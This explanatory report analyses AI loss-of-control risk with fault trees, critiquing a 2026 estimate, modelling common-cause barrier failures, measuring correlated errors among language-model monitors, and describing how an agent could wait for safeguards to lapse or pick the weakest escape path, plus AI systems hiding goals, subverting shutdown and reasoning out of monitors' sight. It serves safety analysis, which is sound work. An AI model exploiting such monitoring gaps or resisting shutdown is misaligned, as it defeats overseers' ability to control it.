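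Repairing this half of the model would require outcomes that cannot overlap, such as full recovery, lasting damage with humans back in control, permanent disempowerment and extinction. Multiplying the conditional probability of each by its severity and adding the results would then give a score that can't exceed 10.

### Where the inputs came from

The preprint has an appendix with notes on the source of each input. According to the notes, the researchers inferred the figures for 12 of the 23 inputs on the left side, with no direct quotation for them. Some of the other notes cite a quotation about something else.

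The 60% failure probability for containment draws on role-playing experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade a person to let it out. He succeeded many times, but not every time. This is some evidence that people can be persuaded to release an AI, but it doesn't measure how often a technical barrier would contain one.

The 40% failure probability for computing limits relies partly on a plan by Gladstone AI, a company that the US State Department commissioned to assess AI risks. The plan drew on conversations with 200 people in government, AI laboratories and other organisations, and it proposes export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI (Claims Journal, 2024). However, a proposal for a safeguard is not evidence of how often the safeguard would fail. The researchers inferred the range from a separate report on slowing the spread of AI.

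For alignment techniques, the notes cite Carlsmith's 40% for the premise that aligned systems are much harder to build, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten existential risk from unaligned AI, and a survey in which the median expert put the risk at 10%. The last two are estimates of the total risk, so they do not belong in a single branch, and none of the three is a failure rate for a technique. The notes also derive the 18% probability of power-seeking from a survey's 5% median for human extinction, without showing how.

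The width of the ranges also looks like a convention, which makes the ranges less informative. The width is exactly the same for all 30 barriers on both sides, from kill switches to rationing, but it would vary if it reflected real disagreement among experts. For international governance, the notes give a range of 40% to 60%, while the calculation uses 45% to 65%.

### Threats that are failed barriers

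Some of the six threats, most clearly the subversion of shutdown mechanisms, are failures of safeguards rather than causes of danger. An AI system that disables its off switch is dangerous only if people have a reason to turn it off, and the model does not include that reason. The barriers against this threat include redundant kill switches, so the calculation for this path starts with a failed shutdown and then multiplies by the probability that shutdown fails.

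In a conventional fault tree, shutdown would be a barrier on the other five paths. Deleting the fifth threat and multiplying the remaining paths by the failure probabilities of the hardware failsafe (65%) and the kill switches (60%) lowers the total from 12.4% to 4.0%, which is less than half the lower end of the reported interval. This alternative diagram is defensible and uses the same numbers, but it doesn't give a better estimate, because it assumes that shutdown fails independently of everything else, even when the AI system has already deceived its developers.

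The sixth threat is that people turn aligned AI into a weapon. The AI would then be doing what its users want, so whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The researchers say elsewhere that they exclude misuse without loss of control. Removing this path reduces the total to 10.0%.

These changes are examples of model uncertainty. Drouin and colleagues recommend testing it by recalculating the result with credible alternative models. The 2026 analysis did not do this, because its sensitivity tests changed only the numerical inputs.

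### Agreement with expert surveys

The paper supports its 12.8% estimate by comparing it with others, including Ord's one in ten for this century, Carlsmith's more than 10% by 2070, and survey figures of 5% to 14%. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because several of the same sources supplied the inputs. Anyone who estimates the parts of a risk by working back from published totals is likely to get a similar total when combining them.

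The comparison also mixes different events. Ord and Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, which in the 2026 model is a possible consequence of losing control. The model's closest equivalent is human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction, at 0.128 × 0.2275 = 2.9%. Including permanent value lock-in raises this to 6.8% if the two consequences are independent. Both figures are below Carlsmith's, so the estimates agree much less when similar events are compared.

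Independent support would require evidence that the researchers did not use to choose the inputs, such as drill results, measured failure rates for monitoring, or estimates from experts who had not seen the published totals.

### What the estimate achieves

The researchers acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They call the inputs subjective and highly uncertain, and state that they assume barriers are independent and threats are mutually exclusive. They warn that the risk could be higher if barriers fail together, and recommend repeating the analysis as better data become available. However, they do not account for these limits in their conclusions, where they still describe the narrow intervals as a sign of robustness and the low severity score as a sign that mitigation can work.

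The most useful part of the preprint is the appendix. To the researchers' knowledge, theirs is the first publicly available, fully quantified bow-tie for loss of control. A reader who disagrees with the 12.8% can find the input responsible and change it, whereas a 10% risk given in an interview comes with nothing to check. For example, a reader who thinks monitoring would catch only one deceptive system in five can raise its failure probability on the third path from 50% to 80%. This increases the probability of that path from 2.7% to 4.3% and the total from 12.4% to 14.1%.

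## Allowing for barriers that fail together

Analysts usually apply the product rule by multiplying the barriers' overall failure rates together. This is correct only if a barrier is no more likely to fail when the others have already failed. In practice, it is often more likely to fail, for one of four reasons.

Two barriers may rely on the same component, as the sprinkler pump and the fire alarm relied on one power supply. A single cause may damage several barriers that share no parts (a common-cause failure), or one barrier's failure may overload or disable the next (a cascading failure). The barriers' designers may also have shared a mistaken assumption, so that all the barriers are weak in the same situation.

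Engineers define these categories differently. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, observe that after almost five decades of analysis there is still no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure. Some definitions would include a shared power supply, and one of the most thorough excludes cascades. The distinctions are still useful because each kind of failure needs a different remedy in a fault tree.

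### The loss of power at Fukushima

All four reasons contributed to the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant on 11 March 2011. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity supply, and a tsunami followed. The wave was 14 metres high and the protective wall was 5.7 metres, according to Inside Climate News' *Japan Failed to Heed Warnings About Tsunami Risk at Nuclear Plants* (2011).

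The plant had diesel generators for such an emergency, and batteries in case the generators failed. The flood was a common cause that disabled both. *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, an article by the International Atomic Energy Agency, quotes an official as saying of the generators, "They were drowned," and adds that some of the batteries were flooded too.

Electricity was also a shared component, needed by the cooling systems, the instruments and the controls for venting the reactor buildings. The IAEA's main report on the accident describes the cascade that followed. Without power, operators were slow to lower the pressure in the reactors, and the delay kept them from pumping in water by other means. The fuel in three reactors overheated and melted.

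The shared assumption was that Japanese nuclear plants could withstand rare natural disasters. Before the accident, the operator had calculated that a tsunami about as high as the 2011 wave was possible, but it added no protection while it studied the risk further. The emergency guidelines did not cover a loss of power at several reactors at once. The plant's probabilistic safety assessments did not include flooding inside the buildings, so the risk analysts overlooked the same hazard as the designers.

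An analyst can draw a shared component as a single basic event that appears in several branches, and the algebra will then account for the dependence, as it did for the administrator's password. A known common cause, such as a flood, can be drawn the same way. For a cascade, the analyst needs the probability that the second barrier fails given that the first has failed, which can go directly into an event tree. But analysts can't draw a mistaken assumption that they share. They can only use the models below to allow for some joint failures without specifying the causes.

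Dependence can also be much stronger in an extreme event than in ordinary operation. Vaishanav found in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the errors from common-cause failures and the usual simplifying assumptions are negligible in the conditions a plant was designed for, but can be significant beyond them. For example, two generators that had only failed separately in forty years would appear independent, even though a flood could disable both.

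### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Barriers can fail together even if they share no parts and nothing damages them. In 1978 software engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and choosing the answer by vote. They hoped that different teams would make different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again now that language models have made programs easy to write.

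Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported a well-known test of that hope. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests, because a shared set might have filtered out common mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their answers with those of another program that they trusted.

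The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed.

In one pair, a program from Virginia failed 323 times and a program from California failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to fail on the same case less than once in the million tests. They failed together 323 times, which was every time the Virginia program failed.

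Some students made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. This variation in difficulty is enough to make failures dependent. Suppose two safeguards each fail in 2% of easy cases and 82% of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. Each then fails 10% of the time overall. Even if they fail independently within each type of case, both fail in 6.8% of cases (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82²), whereas multiplying the overall rates gives 1%.

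They also suggest that ordinary testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, two safeguards that have passed thorough testing could be more alike in their remaining weaknesses than they were before testing.

The experiment covered one fairly small program, and most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, although the one with the most experience of such systems also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson do not conclude that multiple versions are useless, and their data show a large benefit. The average program failed about 700 times in the million cases, while the average pair failed together 13 times. Adding a second program thus cut failures by a factor of about 54, compared with about 1,900 if the programs had failed independently.

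### The correlation between two failures

The usual measure of how strongly two failures go together is their correlation, written ρ. It is zero if the barriers fail independently and positive if they tend to fail together. If the barriers have failure probabilities p1 and p2:

P(both fail) = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the product of the two probabilities. The second comes from the definition of correlation, which is the difference between the joint probability and that product, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of an event with probability p is √(p(1 − p)).

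The failure rates limit how large or small the joint probability can be, whatever the cause of the dependence:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p1, p2)

Two barriers can't fail together more often than the better one fails alone or with the other. If their failure rates add up to more than 100%, they must sometimes fail together. In the 2026 estimate, the hardware failsafe fails 65% of the time and the kill switches fail 60% of the time, so both must fail together between 25% and 60% of the time.

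*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses these formulas for pairs of language models that check the same claims. It reports that the models' errors were positively correlated. The paper's example has failure rates of 10% and 5%. The table adds some intermediate values.

| Correlation | Both fail |
|---|---|
| −0.08 (lowest possible) | 0% |
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% |
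| 0.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 5% |

The correlation can't reach 1 here because the first barrier fails twice as often as the second, so it must sometimes fail alone. The two programs that failed together 323 times had a correlation of 0.59, the highest their failure rates allowed. A moderate correlation may therefore mean that two barriers together are no safer than the more reliable one alone.

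A small correlation matters more when the barriers are more reliable. If two barriers each fail once in a thousand times, a correlation of 0.1 raises the probability of joint failure about a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000. If each fails half the time, the same correlation raises it only from 25% to 27.5%. The barriers in the 2026 estimate are closer to the second case, so dependence could raise that estimate by a small factor, but not a hundredfold.

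### The beta-factor model

Engineers seldom estimate a correlation directly. The method they use most is probably the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a shared cause that disables all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. For two components that each fail with probability q:

P(both fail) = ((1 − β)q)² + βq

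Suppose a plant has two emergency generators that each fail to start once in a hundred attempts, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause that stops both. The probability that both fail independently is 0.009² = 0.000081, and the probability that a shared cause stops both is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The total is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the 0.0001 we would get by assuming that all failures are independent.

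The shared part accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total, and adding generators does not reduce it. A third generator would lower the probability that all of them fail from 0.00108 to just over 0.00100. If the failures were independent, that probability would fall from 0.0001 to 0.000001. Once there are two or three similar barriers, looking for what they have in common is usually better than adding another.

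When plants lack data on β, analysts use expert judgement or a checklist. Rausand and Lundteigen describe one from the international safety standard IEC 61508. Its 37 questions include whether the components are physically separate, how much their designs differ and how well staff are trained. The answers give a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. An older checklist, from 1987, gives values from 0.1% to 30%. Critics of the IEC version find many questions ambiguous and the scores somewhat arbitrary, and note that a plant can make one or two improvements without changing its β.

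An AI developer could usefully ask the same questions about a monitor and a shutdown procedure, such as whether the same staff maintain both or whether both run on the same software. But the scores are based on industrial equipment, so there is little reason to trust the β they would give for AI.

The model also fits some sets of barriers badly. Fleming designed it for identical components, and Rausand and Lundteigen warn that it may give unrealistic results if the components' failure rates differ greatly. The model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every component, but in the programming experiment most joint failures involved only two or three of the 27 programs.

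### Counting shared failures

The alpha-factor model allows for shared causes that disable only some of the components. In a group of m components, each alpha factor is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k of them fail:

αk = nk / (n1 + n2 + ... + nm)

Here nk is the number of recorded events in which k components failed from the same cause. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives a general value of about 0.02 for α2 for a pair of components in American nuclear plants, half the value from older data. At that value, 98 of every 100 failure events in such a pair disable one component and 2 disable both. Each component fails in 51 of those events, 49 alone and 2 with the other, so when one fails, the other has about a 4% chance of failing with it.

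α2 varies widely around the general value. The highest is 0.15, for extreme conditions clogging the moving screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. This is presumably because a storm that blocks one screen often blocks its neighbour.

These figures come from decades of records. Idaho National Laboratory staff search the failure reports of American plants for events with a shared cause, according to the laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*. The laboratory updates the estimates every five years for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that the number of these events is falling, which leaves less data for each new estimate. The database has 164 events for 1997 to 2001, but only 13 for 2017 to 2020.

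With so few events, analysts combine the record for one type of component with a starting estimate based on many types. For one kind of steam-driven pump, only five plants have the two or more pumps needed for a joint failure, and those plants recorded none in 15 years. The published figure for those pumps therefore comes almost entirely from the starting estimate. The NRC points out in its guidance on which components to group together that the uncertainty can also make the risk look too high.

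AI developers have no comparable database. To build one, they would need many similar pairs of safeguards, a record of every failure, and an investigation each time of whether the other safeguard failed too. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 2% of failures are shared, they would need about 150 recorded failures, none of them shared. They could not borrow the 2% from nuclear plants either, because an AI agent trying to escape, unlike a pump, might look for a way past both of its safeguards.

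### The 12.8% estimate with dependent barriers

The 2026 estimate multiplies the failure rates of the barriers on each path, which assumes that the barriers fail independently. The next table changes only that assumption and keeps all of the estimate's central values. In the "fully dependent" columns, the barriers fail together as often as their rates allow, so the probability that all of them fail is the lowest of their failure rates.

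| Threat | All barriers fail: independent | All barriers fail: fully dependent | Path: independent | Path: fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 10.8% | 40% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 11.0% | 40% | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| AI hides its real goals | 13.5% | 45% | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12.4% | 45% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| AI subverts its shutdown mechanisms | 15.6% | 40% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
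| People use aligned AI as a weapon | 24.8% | 45% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Total | | | 12.4% | 37.7% |

The total triples, although each barrier is as reliable as before. The estimate for the last path rises least because that path has only two barriers, so assuming independence lowered the original estimate less.

Full dependence would also change which improvements are worth making. On the first path, containment fails 60% of the time and computing limits fail 40% of the time. Reducing the failure rate of containment to 50% would not change the path's probability, because containment would still fail in every case where computing limits fail. Under independence, the same improvement would lower it by a sixth.

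The same failure rates are also compatible with a total of zero, because on every path they are low enough that, in principle, at least one barrier could always work when the others failed. Designers can try to choose safeguards that cover each other's weaknesses, but the 2026 estimate gives no reason to expect that these would do so perfectly. The four reasons for joint failure all tend to raise the total above the figure that assumes independence, so that figure is nearer the optimistic end of the plausible range than the middle.

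A simple way to get an estimate between the two is to take their weighted average. Suppose the barriers on a path have a one in five chance of being fully dependent and are otherwise independent. For the path on which AI hides its goals, the probability that all the barriers fail becomes 0.8 × 13.5% + 0.2 × 45% = 19.8%, and the path's probability rises from 2.7% to 4.0%. Doing this for every path gives a total of 0.8 × 12.4% + 0.2 × 37.7% ≈ 17.5%.

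This is well above the reported 90% interval, which ends at 14.4%. The assumption behind it is not extreme, since the mixture amounts to a correlation of only 0.16 on the path with two barriers. No data support a weight of one fifth specifically, but readers can substitute their own, because each additional ten percentage points of weight adds about 2.5 points to the total. A weight of 8% is enough to reach the top of the reported interval.

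### Dependence between the paths

Dependence has the opposite effect under an OR gate. If two ignition sources in the boiler room tend to spark at the same time, at least one of them sparks less often than if they sparked independently. In the 2026 estimate, any of the six paths is enough for a loss of control, so the total is lower if paths tend to occur together.

The 37.7% comes from adding the probabilities of the six paths, which assumes that no two occur together. If the paths are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 32%.

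Some barriers, such as limits on computing power, appear on more than one path, which creates some overlap. If each of these is a single safeguard that works against every threat or against none, the analyst should draw it as one event. The table compares these assumptions, with the threats themselves assumed to be independent throughout.

| How the barriers fail | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
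| All independently | 11.8% |
| Independently, but a repeated barrier fails on all its paths at once | 11.4% |
| Fully dependent within each path, with separate paths | 32.3% |
| Fully dependent across all six paths | 26.6% |

Counting each repeated barrier as one event lowers the total by less than half a percentage point, while allowing for dependence within each path raises it by about 20 points. Even if one hidden weakness governs every barrier on every path, as in the last row, the total is more than twice the independent figure. An analyst who ignores both kinds of dependence should therefore expect the errors to cancel only slightly.

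The small change in the second row also hides how much the result depends on a single safeguard, computing limits. When each repeated barrier is drawn as a single event, the probability of losing control is 6.4% if computing limits work and 19% if they fail.

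## Testing whether AI safeguards fail independently

AI developers have no record of joint failures like the one for American nuclear plants. Their evidence is less direct and consists of an analysis on paper of which safety techniques share weaknesses, and measurements of how often language models make the same mistakes.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which techniques for making AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven techniques:

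- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform it.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
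- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one.

The table lists the conditions that could defeat each technique. "Cost" means that developers may not use a technique because it is expensive or makes their systems less capable. "Narrow bad training" refers to the finding that a model trained on one bad task, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave in many other ways.

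| Technique | Cost | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Narrow bad training | Checking is as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
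| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques fit most easily into how companies already train models, and they share five of the seven weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training also share a sixth, collusion. Human feedback avoids it because it uses no second AI. A developer who combines all three techniques may therefore get little more protection than from using just one.

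Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition that could make both fail. But nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice or whether developers could combine it with their usual training.

Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument, not experiment, and call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. In the text they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as prone to neither. In the text they count sudden gains in ability as a weakness of Scientist AI, but in the table they mark this as unclear. In their discussion they treat deception as the only weakness of representation engineering, although the table and the earlier text also include dangerous generalisation. None of these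 inconsistencies affects the three cheapest techniques.

The table also contains no probabilities. Two techniques with the same weakness will not necessarily both fail every time the condition occurs, and some of the conditions may be unlikely. To use the table in a fault tree, an analyst would have to estimate how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails when it occurs.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that models become deceptive early in training. Three techniques each fail 70% of the time if this happens and 10% of the time if it doesn't, so each fails 25% of the time overall. All three then fail together 8.7% of the time, compared with 1.6% if they were independent. If one of them is replaced with a technique that fails half the time, whether or not models are deceptive, the probability that all three fail drops to 6.5%, even though the new technique fails twice as often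 as the old one. This is why Dung and Mai think researchers should often choose a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if a more reliable one is available.

The analysis covers only techniques that make a system safe through training and design. It leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which Dung and Mai consider promising additional layers because they work so differently from those techniques.

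### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, which helps only if the checker notices what the other model got wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random wrong choices would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

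Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would tend to pick the same ones too. The percentages also cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the probability that both are wrong, which is required for a fault tree.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did so, even when their makers and designs differed. In another test, 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and the more accurate models again made more similar errors.

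Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. The simplest version of the measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

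If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for how confident each model is.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. This is only partly independent support for the result from Kim and colleagues, because both teams used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Both teams also tested models from 2025 or earlier, which are much less capable than today's.

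Goel and colleagues had nine AI models grade other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model scored 41%. The preference remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A monitor that resembles the agent it watches may therefore be too lenient.

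### Pairing models from different families

An obvious remedy is to take the checker from a different family of models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families. They had two models at a time judge the same claims separately and counted how often both accepted the same false claim. To determine which claims a model accepted, they mainly used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

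With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The correlation formula explains why the benefit was so small. The next table splits the result for the first type of probe into the part that independent errors would produce and the part that correlation adds. It covers only the three families with more than one model, because the other two families could appear only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average.

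| Share of false claims that both models accept | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from independent errors | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Total | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Half of the total came from the models' individual error rates, and changing the family did not improve those. Shares varied far more between particular pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure each pair than to rely on family names.

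The small benefit also depends on how often these models were wrong, which was roughly one time in five. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions. At a correlation of 0.36, both miss 2.0% of them, and at 0.26 both miss 1.5%, a quarter fewer. If the errors were independent, both would miss only 0.25%. Choosing a different family may therefore help reliable monitors more than Gorbett and colleagues' result suggests, provided it lowers the correlation by as much.

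Another of their results is closer to the conditional failure probability used in an event tree. When the more accurate model of a pair accepted a false claim, the other model failed to reject it about 60% of the time, three times its typical error rate.

Measuring shared errors normally requires someone who knows the right answers, and people overseeing advanced AI may not know them. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial solution using pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer yes, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers. It cannot reveal the rest, because two models that accept the false claim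 and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right.

### From test questions to safeguards

These studies measured errors on test questions, not failures to stop a misaligned system, which might try to deceive the model checking it. The models in Gorbett and colleagues' study judged fixed claims, and the researchers think errors may be more correlated when one model checks what another has written. Six of the 15 models also had their step-by-step reasoning switched off.

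The results also don't cover safeguards of different kinds. A technician who can cut the power is unlikely to share many mistakes with a language model, unless the technician relies on the model to know when to act. An analyst therefore can't copy a correlation of 0.26 or 0.36 into a fault tree for loss of control. The studies do justify rejecting an assumed correlation of zero between two AI monitors unless the developer has tested them together.

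Such a test would not have to be very large. If a developer plants 2,000 forbidden actions and each monitor misses 5%, the first monitor will miss about 100. The second would miss about 5 of those 100 if the monitors failed independently, but about 30 if their failures had a correlation of 0.26. That difference would be easy to see, but the test would cover only the kinds of action the developer thought to plant.

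### Written reasoning as a shared dependency

Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, and this text can reveal what they intend to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and its written reasoning.

Several safeguards may depend on the same text, the model's written reasoning. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three kinds of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Written reasoning can be evidence in all three. Human review may also depend on it indirectly. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards and human review, so a reviewer may never see a case that the monitor doesn't flag.

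This evidence is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. For example, models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best.

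A fault tree should treat uninformative reasoning as one shared event, like the administrator's password. Suppose that when the reasoning is informative, an audit fails 30% of the time and a monitor 20% of the time, independently, and that both always fail when it isn't. If the reasoning is uninformative in 10% of cases, the two safeguards fail together in about 15% of cases. If that share rises to 30%, they fail together in about 34%, even though neither safeguard has changed. The example exaggerates the dependence, because a monitor that also checks actions can still catch something when the reasoning is uninformative. But it shows why a failure rate measured on one model may not apply to the next.

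### When the threat responds to the barriers

Analysts who use a probability of failure on demand assume that the need for a barrier does not depend on whether the barrier is working. This is reasonable when the danger is a broken pump, but a capable agent might wait until a barrier is down before acting.

Suppose two safeguards are each out of action on 5% of days, independently. A danger that arrives on a random day then has a 0.25% chance of meeting neither, but the chance that both are out on at least one day in a year is about 60%. For an agent that could recognise such a day and wait for it, 60% would be the relevant figure, even though the safeguards are independent.

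Risk analysts argued about a similar problem after 2006, when the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism assessment. The assessment used an event tree that ran from a terrorist group's decision to attack to the consequences. Experts assigned probabilities to the group's choices, such as its target, as they might to an earthquake or a reactor fault.

DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticised the mathematics, the complexity of the models and the treatment of terrorists' behaviour. Its central objection, in a draft that DHS later quoted, was that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

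Five members of the review committee repeated the case in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that the same method would have made the risk of the 11 September 2001 attacks look insignificant, because experts would have given small probabilities to terrorists targeting the World Trade Center and to their using planes as weapons, then multiplied them.

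The analogy is weaker than the objection it supports. Any single detailed scenario has a small probability, but the total over all scenarios can still be large. The more serious problem is that fixed probabilities don't change when the defences do. If a city protects one target, the attackers may switch to another. An event tree with fixed probabilities leaves out this switch, so it overstates how much the protection reduces the risk.

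### An agent that chooses the weakest path

Parnell and colleagues describe three alternatives, all of which calculate what the adversary would do instead of asking experts for its probability. The first is a decision tree that treats the adversary's choices as decisions made to achieve its aims and assigns probabilities only to the remaining events. The second has three stages: the defender invests in protection, the adversary sees this and responds, and the defender reacts with the resources that the investment provided. The third is a game-theoretic model in which each side's best moves depend on the other's, and which also allows for variation in the outcomes.

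A small example shows the difference for AI. Suppose an agent could escape by any of three paths, and the barriers on them fail 2%, 10% and 30% of the time. If q1, q2 and q3 are these failure rates and w1, w2 and w3 are the probabilities that the agent tries each path, an ordinary event tree gives:

P(escape) = w1q1 + w2q2 + w3q3

With equal probabilities, the result is 14%. But an agent that knows which barriers are weakest and makes one attempt will take the third path, so the right formula is:

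P(escape) = max(q1, q2, q3) = 30%

The table also includes an agent that is often mistaken. It picks the weakest path 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time.

| Barriers | Picks at random | Often picks the weakest | Always picks the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Failure rate on second path cut from 10% to 1% | 11% | 19% | 30% |
| Failure rate on third path cut from 30% to 1% | 4% | 7% | 10% |

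Improving the second path does nothing against an agent that always finds the weakest path, because the agent would not use the second. Improving the third path helps a great deal, but the risk falls only to 10% because the agent then switches to the second. Beyond that point, the developer should spend money on the second path instead. Averaging over the three paths, or testing each equally often, would hide both effects.

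### How clever should the adversary be?

In its reply to the draft review, DHS (2008) denied that the assessment had ignored terrorists' intelligence. It had asked intelligence analysts for the probabilities, and they had considered what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. One committee member had defended this approach at a meeting. DHS also argued that the alternatives assumed too much, because terrorists would not always know which choices would do the most harm. Even the US government, with far better models, could not always predict this. A realistic decision model would require data on what consequences terrorists expected, which nobody had.

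DHS added that experts disagreed about whether analysts should use fixed probabilities for terrorism, and it planned to explore other methods. A simpler analysis that DHS had run alongside the event tree confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings.

An expert's probability can reflect an adversary's intentions, so an event tree can describe the risk under today's defences. The tree is much less useful for deciding which defence to improve, because the expert would have to give a new probability for every possible change. The alternatives handle those changes better, but they can exaggerate the danger by assuming that the adversary always finds the best option.

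The same objection applies to AI, since current models are not consistent strategists, a view that AISI's tests give some support. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. When testers told Claude Mythos 5.2 to break out of a simulated test environment, it refused in 64% of the runs. Monitors caught almost every attempt that required the most complicated actions.

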